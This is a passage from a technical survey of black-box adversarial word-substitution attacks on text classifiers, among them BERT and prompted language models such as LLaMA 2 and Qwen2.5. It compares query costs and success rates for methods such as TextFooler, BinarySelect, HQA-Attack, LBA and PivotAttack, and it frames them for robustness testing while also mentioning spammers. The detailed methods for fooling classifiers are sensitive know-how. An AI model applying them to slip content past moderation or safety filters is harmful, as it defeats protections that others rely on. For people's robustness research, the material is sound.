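Real attacks usually need more candidates than this. TextFooler used 166 queries per text against BERT on film-review sentences averaging 20 words, so roughly 145 of the queries tested candidates. It cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, and human readers usually gave the altered reviews their original label. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random instead of ranking them, and changed the same share, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

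They also tried removing the sentence-level similarity filter. The attack then needed 131 queries and left accuracy at 6.2%. Requiring a closer paraphrase means the attacker needs about a quarter more queries and succeeds less often.

### PWWS: judging a word by its best replacement

A word can strongly affect the classifier's prediction and still be a poor target if none of its synonyms lowers the classifier's confidence much. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) account for this in their attack, PWWS, presented in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. PWWS draws synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database. For a name, it also considers the name of the same type that occurs most often in texts from other classes.

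For every word $w_i$, PWWS finds the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class the most, and calls that drop $\Delta P_i^*$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The words with the highest products of the two come first:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

Suppose that in the review, "funny" has a saliency of 0.35 and "warm" has 0.22, but replacing only "warm" with "cordial" lowers the probability by 0.30, while replacing only "funny" with "humorous" lowers it by 0.24. TextFooler then starts with "funny", and PWWS starts with "warm". In PWWS, the best available synonym for each word largely decides the order, because two saliencies can differ by at most 1, which limits one word's weight to about 2.7 times another's.

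On long film reviews, PWWS cut the accuracy of a convolutional network, an older type of classifier, from 86.6% to 5.5% while replacing 3.8% of the words. Ordering the words by saliency alone left accuracy at 9.6% and replaced 14.4% of the words. But PWWS tries every synonym of every word before it changes anything. If 11 words in the 20-word review have five synonyms each, that takes 1 + 20 + 55 = 76 queries before the first replacement.

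### Drawing replacements from a masked language model

BERT is a masked language model, meaning that its original training consisted partly of filling in blanks, so it can suggest words that fit the rest of a sentence. An attacker can run a copy of BERT to propose replacements without querying the target.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by deletion, as TextFooler does. It then hides the chosen word and uses BERT to predict the 50 most likely words to fill the gap. Because these predictions don't use the hidden word, they may include "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore discards candidates that bring the similarity score below 0.8, and replacements that are a different part of speech from the original word. It can also insert a new word beside the chosen one, which keeps all the original words.

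When BAE only replaced words, it was weaker than TextFooler against a BERT classifier on film-review sentences, leaving accuracy at 44.1% compared with TextFooler's 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT don't disturb a classifier built from BERT very much. Allowing BAE to replace a word and then insert another lowered accuracy to 19.2%.

TextFooler's 30.7% is also well above the 11.5% that Jin and colleagues measured on the same dataset, with BERT again the target. The altered texts had an average similarity score of 0.65 in the original test and 0.90 in the BAE comparison, so a stricter filter there probably explains much of the difference.

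*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) hides words only to rank them. To find replacements, it gives BERT the complete text and takes the top suggestions at every position. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving it visible keeps BERT's suggestions closer to "cat". Using the complete text also needs only one run of BERT per text. When BERT splits a word into several pieces, the attack combines the suggestions for each piece and ranks the results by how natural they sound. In sentiment tasks, it removes antonyms with a dictionary because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

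### Where the queries go in a long text

For a text of $n$ words, the cost of any attack that ranks by deletion or masking is

$$Q = 1 + n + \sum_{j=1}^{r} c_j$$

where $r$ is the number of words the attack tries to replace and $c_j$ is the number of candidates it tests for the $j$th one. The ranking cost $n$ grows in step with the text. The replacement cost grows much more slowly, because a long text doesn't need many more changes than a short one. As the word counts given earlier for BERT-Attack show, film reviews five times as long as news items needed only about three more changes.

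The approximate share of queries used for the original text and the ranking is $n + 1$ divided by the average number of queries that Li and colleagues report against BERT.

| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler queries | Share on ranking | BERT-Attack queries | Share on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 12% | 213 | 21% |
| Yelp business reviews | 157 | 743 | 21% | 273 | 58% |
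| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 1,134 | 19% | 454 | 48% |
| Fake-news articles | 885 | 4,403 | 20% | 1,558 | 57% |

Ranking words never uses most of TextFooler's queries, because TextFooler tests so many candidate replacements. For BERT-Attack, which needs fewer candidates, ranking uses about half of the queries or more on all three sets of long texts. Once an attack has good replacements, the obvious way to save queries is to use fewer of them to choose which words to replace.

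### BinarySelect: finding a word by halving the text

Ghosh and Rusert replace word-by-word deletion with BinarySelect. This method removes each half of the text in turn, selects the half whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence more, and repeats the process on that half until one word is left.

In the 20-word review, removing the first ten words takes out the criticism and raises the confidence, while removing the last ten takes out the praise and makes the confidence collapse. The search therefore moves into the last ten words, then narrows to "warm and truly funny performance", then to "funny performance", and finally to "funny". This takes four splits and eight queries, whereas deleting each word in turn takes 20 queries. For a text of $n$ words, finding the first word to replace takes about $2\log_2 n$ queries.

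BinarySelect stores every score in a tree, so it doesn't have to start again to find the second word. It returns to the unexplored piece whose removal lowered confidence the most. If that piece is "warm and truly", it finds "warm" in four more queries. On IMDB reviews, BinarySelect needed 57 queries on average to find ten words, while ranking by deletion needed 231. On AG News, it needed 36, only slightly fewer than the 40 for ranking by deletion.

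BinarySelect doesn't always find the words that matter most. If "funny" stood in the same half as "thin" and "old", removing that half would take out praise and criticism together, and the confidence might barely move. Among 1,000 IMDB reviews, the word whose deletion affected the confidence most was missing from BinarySelect's first ten in 583 cases. On AG News it was missing in 255.

Ghosh and Rusert then built two attacks that differed only in how they chose words. Both could replace up to 15 words with WordNet synonyms. The table gives the results for deletion first and BinarySelect second. Success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after each attack. ALBERT and DistilBERT are relatives of BERT, and the LSTM is an older network that reads text in sequence.

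| Target | Yelp queries | Yelp success | IMDB queries | IMDB success | AG News queries | AG News success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 217 → 150 | 56% → 48% | 318 → 172 | 47% → 32% | 111 → 111 | 53% → 51% |
| DistilBERT | 208 → 141 | 67% → 51% | 305 → 156 | 62% → 40% | 121 → 124 | 38% → 36% |
| BERT | 222 → 150 | 53% → 47% | 317 → 173 | 44% → 28% | 125 → 127 | 37% → 35% |
| RoBERTa | 239 → 172 | 45% → 34% | 332 → 182 | 44% → 26% | 119 → 121 | 44% → 41% |
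| LSTM | 181 → 119 | 88% → 66% | 274 → 136 | 70% → 38% | 104 → 112 | 53% → 49% |

In their abstract, Ghosh and Rusert feature the result for BERT on Yelp, where BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries and its success rate was five points lower, the smallest loss on either set of long reviews. On IMDB, it used 45% fewer queries against BERT but lost more than a third of the successes. A spammer with many messages to send cares about the number of queries per success, which is the average number of queries divided by the success rate. On IMDB, that number fell from about 710 to 610, or roughly 15%.

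Without the cap on changed words, BinarySelect needed more queries than deletion, 746 against 578 for BERT on IMDB. If an attack explores nearly every word, the halving search has to score all the larger pieces of text too, which almost doubles the number of queries needed to find words. An attacker who knew in advance how many words had to be changed in each text could always pick the method that needed fewer queries. For DistilBERT on IMDB, such an attacker would have needed 341 queries, compared with 407 for deletion. Ghosh and Rusert tried to guess how many words had to be changed from the classifier's initial confidence, but this took 419 queries at best.

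### Hybrid Select and Dynamic Select

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* tries to keep the reduction in queries without lowering the attack's success rate. It first generalises the halving search to $N$ pieces. With $N = 2$ this is BinarySelect, and with $N$ equal to the number of words it is ordinary deletion.

Hybrid Select splits the text until the current piece is shorter than a threshold, usually 10% of the original length, and then deletes the words in that piece one by one. In a 200-word review with $N = 3$, the pieces shrink from 200 words to about 67, 22 and 7. The splitting takes nine queries, and testing the last seven words brings the total to 16. A sentence-level version starts by removing whole sentences, so the first cuts don't break sentences apart.

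Dynamic Select chooses $N$ based on the length of the text. It sorts a separate set of validation texts into five length bands and finds the $N$ that needed the fewest queries in each. For IMDB, the best $N$ was 3 in the three shortest bands, 2 in the fourth, and 6 in the longest. For AG News, it was 2 in every band. A combined method uses this choice of $N$ within Hybrid Select.

The next table compares ordinary deletion with Hybrid Select at $N = 3$, with no limit on how many words can be changed. Each cell gives the number of queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets. Rotten Tomatoes consists of film-review sentences averaging 20 words. The last four models were originally built to generate text, and DeBERTa is another variant of BERT.

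| Target | IMDB | Yelp | AG News | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 → 392 (99% → 98%) | 329 → 346 (98% → 98%) | 153 → 138 (73% → 72%) | 50 → 38 (78% → 77%) |
| DeBERTa | 303 → 302 (70% → 70%) | 462 → 497 (95% → 96%) | 154 → 138 (78% → 77%) | 60 → 49 (91% → 89%) |
| GPT-2 | 593 → 475 (90% → 98%) | 355 → 367 (96% → 96%) | 156 → 146 (72% → 71%) | 49 → 38 (95% → 95%) |
| GPT-Neo | 462 → 457 (98% → 97%) | 323 → 289 (97% → 96%) | 153 → 134 (71% → 70%) | 48 → 36 (95% → 95%) |
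| T5 | 412 → 392 (99% → 99%) | 525 → 543 (74% → 69%) | 171 → 159 (67% → 66%) | 58 → 48 (90% → 89%) |
| Llama 3 | 430 → 427 (98% → 100%) | not tested | 155 → 152 (67% → 66%) | not tested |

Hybrid Select mostly avoids BinarySelect's drop in successful attacks, but its query savings are modest. It needed fewer queries in 18 of the 22 combinations, sometimes only a handful fewer, and more for four of the five models on Yelp. It saved the largest share of queries on the shortest texts, although long texts have the most deletions to save.

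The sentence-level version did better on IMDB, where it lowered the average for DistilBERT to 362 queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency* reports a best saving of 25.82% and gives a drop from 484 queries to 362 as an example. But 484 is the average for BinarySelect, and the saving compared with ordinary deletion is 15%.

Dynamic Select on its own beat deletion in only one of the 22 combinations, GPT-2 on IMDB. The combined method did better on queries, but its success rate on IMDB was 69% against GPT-2 and 73% against GPT-Neo, compared with 90% and 98% for deletion.

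The same paper runs two attacks that require more computation, PWWS and CLARE, on DistilBERT with IMDB reviews. CLARE uses a masked language model to replace, insert and merge words.

| Attack | Success | Queries per success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level Hybrid Select, $N = 3$ | 98% | 362 | 9% |
| PWWS | 100% | 1,498 | 5% |
| CLARE | 100% | 29,460 | 1% |

The attacks that used fewer queries changed more words. If one attack needs few queries and another makes almost invisible changes, a defender shouldn't assume that a single attack does both.

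### Averages that leave out failures

The Hybrid Select figures count only successful attacks. This makes little difference when nearly every attack succeeds. Against DistilBERT on IMDB, BinarySelect averaged 484 queries over successful attacks and 504 over all texts. But when it could change at most 15 words, it succeeded on only 37% of texts, and averaged 82 queries over successful attacks and 141 over all texts.

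Leaving out failures can also exaggerate the difference between two attacks. In Ghosh and Rusert's test on BERT with IMDB reviews, BinarySelect used 45% fewer queries across all texts and 59% fewer across successful attacks. The second figure is higher partly because BinarySelect failed on more of the difficult texts, which were then excluded from its average.

### Combinations that a greedy search misses

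TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack are all greedy, meaning they choose the best replacement for one word before moving to the next and don't revisit earlier choices. Suppose that replacing either of two words alone slightly raises the classifier's confidence in its original prediction, but replacing both changes the prediction. TextFooler rejects the first replacement because it doesn't help, so it never tries the pair.

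Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, compare the number of texts a greedy search considers with the number of possible texts. If each of 11 words has five synonyms, a greedy search considers at most 56 texts, while choosing among the original and five synonyms at all 11 positions gives $6^{11}$, or about 363 million.

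A genetic algorithm explores more of these combinations by keeping a population of altered texts and mixing them. Earlier versions needed many queries. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a genetic attack from 2018 used 6,493 queries per IMDB review, while BERT-Attack used 454 and reduced the classifier's accuracy far more.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a newer genetic attack called GAversary. Each member of its population is a list of word replacements, with up to five at the start. Members that bring the classifier closer to a mistake are more likely to become parents, and a child inherits each of its parents' replacements with probability one half. A mutation then picks a word at random, finds replacements that suit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that moves the prediction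 furthest. Picking words at random helps the search avoid getting stuck where a search that followed a fixed ranking would.

On film-review sentences, GAversary cut a convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. GAversary also changed more of the words (21%, compared with 13% for BAE) and used more queries (92, compared with 59). It was much weaker against BERT on AG News, where it left accuracy at 73.2%. Singh and colleagues set no limit on similarity or part of speech, so some of the gain comes from looser rules. In one review, GAversary changed "figures from the real-life story" to "numerals from the real-life story".

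The count of 92 queries is also surprisingly low. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Even 20 members with five changes each should need more than 92 queries if the attack tests several candidates per change. Either many attacks succeed before the first population is complete, or the count leaves out some of these tests.

Bayesian optimisation uses past queries more economically. Lee and colleagues fit a statistical model to the texts already tested, use it to predict how well untested ones would work, and query the most promising. The model measures how alike two texts are by comparing them position by position:

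$$K(s,s') = \sigma^2 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w_i']}{\beta_i}\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[w_i \ne w_i']$ is 1 where the words differ and 0 where they match, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. If changing position $i$ has a large effect on the classifier, the fitted $\beta_i$ is small. The attack learns which words matter as it goes, without deleting each one first. It works through a long text in blocks, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of positions. After it succeeds, it uses more queries to search for an adversarial text with fewer changes. Lee and colleagues report more successes, fewer queries and fewer changed words than earlier attacks in all their experiments.

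### When the interface rounds the scores

All these methods rely on small changes in confidence, which an interface may not show. If the correct class leads by 7 points in raw score and deleting the most important word cuts the lead to 6, the probability falls from 99.91% to 99.75%. An interface that returns whole percentages gives 100% both times, so this word looks no more important than "the". The overconfident classifiers described earlier cause the same problem even without rounding.

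When removing a single word doesn't visibly change the confidence, attackers can remove ten at once, which may lower it enough to notice, and then narrow the search. Once a few replacements have brought the confidence down to 90%, the effects of single words become visible again.

Some published attacks, such as BERT-Attack and GAversary, avoid the problem by assuming access to raw scores. That assumption suits a tester who owns the model and wants to measure the worst case. To estimate what an outside attacker could achieve, the tester should run the attack through the customer interface, with its rounding in place.

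## Testing with labels only: finding altered texts in few queries

Rounding confidence scores hides small changes in them, and an interface that returns only the predicted class hides the scores entirely. In the 20-word review used earlier, replacing "funny" with "humorous" brings the attacker much closer to changing the prediction, but the label stays "positive", so the attacker can't distinguish this replacement from a useless one.

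The number of queries a blind search takes grows quickly with the number of words that must change. Suppose 11 of the words have five synonyms each, no single replacement flips the label, and exactly one pair does. The attacker must try all 55 single replacements and then search 1,375 pairs, finding the right one after about 690 more queries on average. If flipping the label takes three replacements, there are 20,625 combinations to search.

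### Starting from a text that already fools the model

The first label-only attacks avoided this problem by starting with a heavily changed text that already fools the classifier. The attacker can restore one word and check whether the text still fools the classifier, so every answer is useful. The goal is to find the text closest to the original that still fools the classifier. Measuring similarity to the original requires no queries, because the attacker computes it with their own sentence encoder.

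Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced this approach for word replacement. Later papers call their attack HLBB, HLA or HLGA. It has three stages:

1. Pick 30% of the words at random and replace them one after another with random synonyms until the prediction changes.
2. Restore each replaced word on its own and note which restorations leave the text adversarial. Then restore those words in order of the similarity they bring back, stopping before the attack fails.
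3. Improve the remaining replacements with a genetic algorithm, which breeds only texts that fool the classifier and favours those most similar to the original.

Against BERT on long film reviews, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words cut this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm cut it to 3.1%. On film-review sentences, the whole attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 7.4% while changing 10.7% of the words. TextFooler lowered accuracy only to 11.5% and changed more words, even though it uses the model's confidence scores.

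HLBB did better with less information partly because it could query freely. Maheshwary and colleagues limited the search to 100 generations but set no limit on queries. Improving one word can require testing up to 50 synonyms, so a generation of 30 texts can take about 1,500 queries.

Two attacks from 2022, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, replace HLBB's genetic algorithm with estimated gradients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *HQA-Attack* that TextHoaxer treats word replacements as movements in embedding space and adjusts them to raise similarity to the original and change fewer words. LeapAttack moves the text close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes, and uses random trials to estimate which way to move it next. Both use fewer queries than HLBB but waste some on inaccurate estimates.

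HQA-Attack uses no gradients. At each step it restores the original word that most increases similarity to the original text, then recalculates, because each restoration changes how much the next would help. For each word that must stay changed, it tests five random synonyms and keeps the best one that still fools the classifier. It then compares five synonyms of that word by similarity alone, which requires no queries to the classifier, to choose a direction in embedding space for the final replacement.

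Against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, 38.6% of the words differed from the original after the random start, and 6.3% did in HQA-Attack's final texts. Most of this reduction came from restoring original words. When Liu and colleagues picked the remaining synonyms at random instead of optimising them, the figure rose only to 7.9%.

Restoration also uses up a small query budget. Changing 38.6% of the words in a 152-word review alters about 59 words. If every restoration that can work does so on the first try, the attack needs 59 queries, one for each changed word. In the worst case it needs 59 + 58 + … + 1, or 1,770. An attack that stops early returns a text with many unnecessary changes.

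Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries in their main tests. Against BERT on AG News, HQA-Attack changed 11.0% of the words and TextHoaxer changed 15.8%. They also attacked commercial text classifiers from Google and Alibaba with 350 queries per text. On Google's service, the two attacks changed almost the same share of words (7.12% and 7.18%), but HQA-Attack's texts scored higher on similarity (0.82 versus 0.76).

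All these attacks begin with the same random start, so in a shared test they all succeed on the same texts. Liu and colleagues say so and give one accuracy figure for all the attacks they compare. On Yelp, the random start reduced BERT's accuracy to 0.6%. That figure shows how easily a classifier fails when an attacker may swap a large share of the words for loose synonyms. Only the quality of the final texts can show whether HQA-Attack searches better than its rivals.

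### LBA: deciding which texts are worth a query

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) keep the random start but change the search that follows. They argue that earlier label-only attacks are greedy, like TextFooler, and so miss some combinations of words. LBA instead takes a random walk through the possible texts, using a rule from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a statistical method for drawing examples from a collection too large to list.

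1. Make a random start that fools the classifier, and restore some of the words. Only the positions that are still changed take part in the search.
2. Pick one of those positions at random and put a random synonym there.
3. Calculate an acceptance rate $\alpha$ for this candidate, without querying the target.
4. Draw a random number between 0 and a fixed limit $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller, discard the candidate and go back to step 2.
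5. Otherwise, make the candidate the current text and query the target. If the prediction is wrong, restore as many original words as possible and save the text if it is the best so far.

With $x^*$ for the current text and $x'$ for the candidate, the acceptance rate is

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')\,g(x^*\mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\,g(x'\mid x^*)}\right), \qquad \pi(x') = A(x')\cdot Q(x',x)$$

The $g$ terms depend on how similar each text is to the original, and their ratio stays close to 1 if that similarity barely changes. The factor $A$ comes from past label flips. If $f(j)$ counts how often position $j$ was among the changed words in earlier successful texts, then a candidate that changes position $j$ gets

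$$A(x') = \frac{e^{f(j)}}{\sum_t e^{f(t)}}$$

The factor $Q$ measures text quality:

$$Q = 0.25\,S + 0.50\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,P$$

$S$ is the similarity score, and $C$ is the reduction in changed words since the random start. $G$ is 0 if the candidate adds grammatical errors and 1 otherwise. $P$ depends on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The published formula for $P$ increases with perplexity, which would reward clumsy writing. But in the paper's tuning, giving $G$ and $P$ more weight produced more fluent texts, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

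Suppose the current text came from changing "funny", which took part in three earlier flips, and the candidate changes "old", which took part in one. The ratio of the two $A$ values is $e^{1-3}$, or about 0.14. If $Q$ rises from 0.75 to 0.80, $\alpha$ is still about 0.14, so with $\beta = 1$ the attack queries the candidate about one time in seven. It would always query a candidate that changed "funny" again and raised $Q$ by the same amount.

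The record of past flips helps LBA find candidates that change the label. On film-review sentences from MR, 28.8% of the candidates it accepted flipped the label, compared with 21.8% when it selected them by quality alone.

Guo and colleagues based their query budgets on TextFooler, which averaged 110 queries on MR, 255 on AG News, 406 on Yelp and 733 on IMDB. The smallest budget for each dataset is about half that average, including the queries for the random start. The table shows the average share of words each attack changed against BERT under these smallest budgets. All five attacks have the same success rate because they share that random start.

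| Dataset | Queries | Success | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 25.4% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 14.3% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 17.2% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 14.1% | 19.9% | 17.9% | 4.2% |

LBA's similarity scores were also the highest in each row, and both human readers and GPT-4o gave the original label to its texts more often than to those from the other attacks.

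On short texts, a larger query budget removes most of this advantage. With 150 queries on MR, LBA changed 12.1% of the words and HQA-Attack 14.4%, and their similarity scores were both about 0.87. On IMDB, the gap remained even with 1,000 queries: LBA changed 3.7% of the words, and TextHoaxer, the next best, changed 8.8%. Testers who can query their own classifier freely therefore gain little from LBA on single sentences but may gain a lot on long reviews.

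Guo and colleagues also ran TextFooler under the same query budgets, with access to confidence scores. It succeeded on only 13.7% of MR texts with 50 queries and 32.2% of Yelp texts with 200. It did worse than the label-only attacks, despite having more information, because it uses many of its queries to rank words by deletion. On an average Yelp review, this ranking takes about 152 queries and leaves fewer than 50 for replacements. The label-only attacks skip the ranking, and their random start may change far more words than TextFooler would.

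### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold the prediction

Liang and colleagues start from the original text and work outwards. As described earlier, PivotAttack keeps some words fixed, alters others at random and counts how often the label survives. For a fixed set of words $S$, it estimates the probability of survival:

$$p_S = \Pr\big[f(z) = f(x)\big]$$

where $z$ is a random altered copy that still contains every word in $S$. If $p_S$ is high, the words in $S$ are holding the prediction in place, and the attacker should replace those words first. Liang and colleagues call such a group a pivot set.

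Measuring $p_S$ precisely for every possible set would take too many queries, so the attack needs a rule for choosing which sets to query more. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Here each candidate set is a machine, each query is a pull, and an unchanged label is a payout.

An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a range of plausible values for each $p_S$. If a share $r$ of $N$ copies kept the label, the range contains every $q$ for which

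$$N\left(r\ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\right) < b$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in brackets measures how badly a true rate of $q$ would fit the observed share. The number $b$ controls how wide the range is. With $b = 0.16$, the value PivotAttack uses for its first check, four surviving labels out of five give a lower limit of 0.69, and 40 out of 50 give 0.77. The algorithm divides the sets into those above and below a target for $p_S$. It then uses its next queries to test the set above the target with the lowest lower limit and the set below it with the highest upper limit, because these are the hardest to tell apart.

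The attack as a whole runs as follows:

1. Make five copies of the text with random words masked. If the label survives so often that a flip looks unlikely, give up and save the remaining queries.
2. Start with an empty pivot set and use the bandit algorithm to add the best word, then the next best. Stop when the estimate of $p_S$ is reliably above 0.85 or the search has used 80% of the budget.
3. Replace the pivot words, drawing on each word's 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings and preferring replacements that keep the similarity score high.
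4. If queries remain, go on to the other words in the order suggested by the estimates from step 2.

PivotAttack skips any text that changes too many words. The limit $h$ starts at 10% and loosens while plenty of queries remain:

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\ 0.1 + \frac{\text{queries left}}{\text{words in the text}}\right)$$

For a 133-word review with 20 queries left, the second term allows 25%, unless the maximum $h_{\max}$ is lower. Liang and colleagues list the 10% base among their settings but not the maximum.

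They describe the bandit search as rigorous, and KL-LUCB does guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen set's $p_S$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best available. But they set $\delta = 0.85$ and $\epsilon = 0.9$, which guarantees only a 15% chance of being within 0.9 of the best on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is practically empty. Stricter settings would be hard to use because they require more queries, and with a limit of 100 queries the search gets at most 80, which is less than one for each word of an average Yelp review.

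The search is still useful as a heuristic. With 100 queries against an LSTM, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of MR texts and 16.8% of Yelp texts. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot set at random, these rates fell to 46.0% and 13.7%, so most of the successes didn't depend on finding the right words first.

With 100 queries against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR texts and 9.7% of Yelp texts. It beat seven other label-only attacks on three of five datasets. It tied on Yelp with HyGloadAttack, which uses a random start, and lost to it on Amazon reviews, 15.5% to 16.3%.

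PivotAttack's successful texts differ from the originals by about one word on average. It changed 5.9% of the words on MR, where texts average 18 words, and 1.0% on Yelp, where they average 133. Liang and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to how it handles combinations of words, but most successes on these two datasets probably needed only one replacement. If so, about one Yelp review in ten had a single word that PivotAttack could find within 100 queries and replace to change the label.

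### Why one paper reports 97% and another under 10%

LBA and PivotAttack both attack BERT on Yelp using only labels and few queries, but LBA's reported success rate is 97.1% and PivotAttack's is 9.7%. The difference comes mostly from the rules of the two tests. LeapAttack, which is tested in both papers, has a success rate of 97.1% in one and 6.1% in the other.

A third paper, *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026), helps to separate the causes. It tests LeapAttack with 1,000 queries under a strict limit on changes. Xiao and Liang also worked on PivotAttack, so the two papers share much of their set-up. The table shows LeapAttack's results on Yelp in all three papers.

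| Test | Target | Queries | Limit on changed words | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBA's comparison | BERT | 200 | none stated | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| PivotAttack's comparison | BERT | 100 | 10%, looser when queries remain | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| PivotAttack's comparison | DistilBERT | 100 | 10%, looser when queries remain | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| OASIS's comparison | DistilBERT | 1,000 | 10%, and similarity at least 0.9 | 52.0% | 4.3% |

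In LBA's comparison, an attack counts as successful once its random start fools the classifier, even if it never restores enough of the original words to make the text convincing. HLBB changed 39.3% of the words on AG News, more than the 30% its inventors allowed for the random start. With a 10% limit, many of these texts would count as failures. Liang and colleagues probably held every rival to their limit, since no rival changed more than 8.2% of the words on average in any classification task, but they don't say so outright.

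When the number of changed words is limited, the query budget matters a great deal because the attack has to restore original words until the text is under the limit. A random start that changes 50 words of a 133-word review needs at least 37 successful restorations to get below 10%, and failed attempts also use queries. Between the two DistilBERT tests, the budget rose from 100 to 1,000 queries, and the success rate rose from 7.6% to 52.0% for LeapAttack and from 7.0% to 63.8% for TextHoaxer.

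The starting point also affects how an attack fails when it can make only a few queries. An attack that works backwards from a random start usually has a text that fools the classifier, but the text is badly written, which shows up as a high perturbation rate. PivotAttack works forwards from the original, so it usually ends with a well-written text that the classifier still gets right, which shows up as a low success rate.

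Neither paper tests the other's attack, so their results don't directly show which is better under the same conditions. The Yelp figures do allow a partial comparison. LBA's successful texts there changed 8.15% of the words on average, so at least 18.5% of them must have changed less than 10%. LBA's success rate under a 10% limit is therefore at least 18%, and probably much higher. That is well above PivotAttack's 9.7%, though LBA's figure is for 200 queries rather than 100. On MR, LBA's average of 14.0% is over the limit, so the same calculation gives no lower bound.

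### Running several attacks in a row

OASIS combines three attacks, running HQA-Attack first, then VIWHard and then TextHacker. Each attack starts from the original text with the queries the previous one left unused, and the chain stops at the first altered text that meets all the limits. Chen and colleagues chose this order by testing chains on 100 film-review sentences with their own copy of BERT, then used it unchanged on other datasets and models.

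The gain from chaining attacks varies a lot. With 1,000 queries against a convolutional network on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences, the chain succeeded on 52.3% of the texts, while no single attack exceeded 36.5%. Against DistilBERT on Yelp, it reached 75.1%, barely above HQA-Attack's 73.9%. The first result matters to testers because when one attack fails on a text, another may succeed with the same total budget.

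### Results on language models

Guo et al. and Liang et al. also attacked language models that they had prompted to act as classifiers. LBA had 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp, and PivotAttack had 100 on each. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the share of words changed.

| Model | Attack | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | LBA | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
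| Vicuna 1.5, 7 billion | LBA | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | LBA | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | PivotAttack | 62.2%, 4.8% | 39.8%, 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | PivotAttack | 44.1%, 6.4% | 16.1%, 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | PivotAttack | 32.1%, 6.4% | 3.9%, 1.6% |

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so we can't assume that current models fail at the same rates. It is also unclear which model "GPT-4o" was, because Guo and colleagues list it under the name of a text-to-speech version of GPT-4o mini. LBA had to change more than a fifth of the words to fool that model on Yelp. Some of the replacements were also poor. In a restaurant review used to fool LLaMA 2, LBA replaced "notch" in "top notch" with "buttocks".

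Random variation in the models' answers may account for a few successes. Guo and colleagues ran LLaMA 2 and Vicuna at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves a little randomness in the output, so an unaltered text near the decision boundary could receive a different label on a second try. A tester can check for this by sending each successful text several times.

PivotAttack's highest success rates are the weakest evidence of how well it works. With 100 queries, it succeeded on 93.5% of the Yahoo Answers questions that Qwen2.5, without training on the task, had sorted correctly into ten topics. But the model had sorted only 23.7% of the questions correctly before the attack, so many of its right answers may have been close to guesses. After training on the task, its accuracy rose to 64.0% and the attack's success rate fell to 46.2%.

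The OASIS results for the same untrained model differ sharply from these. LeapAttack succeeded on 92.8% of the Yahoo questions with 100 queries in PivotAttack's comparison, but on only 33.6% with 1,000 queries in OASIS's. More queries can't make an attack weaker, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The requirement of a similarity score of at least 0.9 may explain part of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how easily the model fails.

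Prompting Qwen2.5 to reason step by step, rather than giving it a plain instruction, also made PivotAttack less successful on SST-2. The attack's success rate fell from 53.2% to 46.8% against the untrained model and from 30.3% to 25.7% against the trained one.

### How to read a claim about few queries

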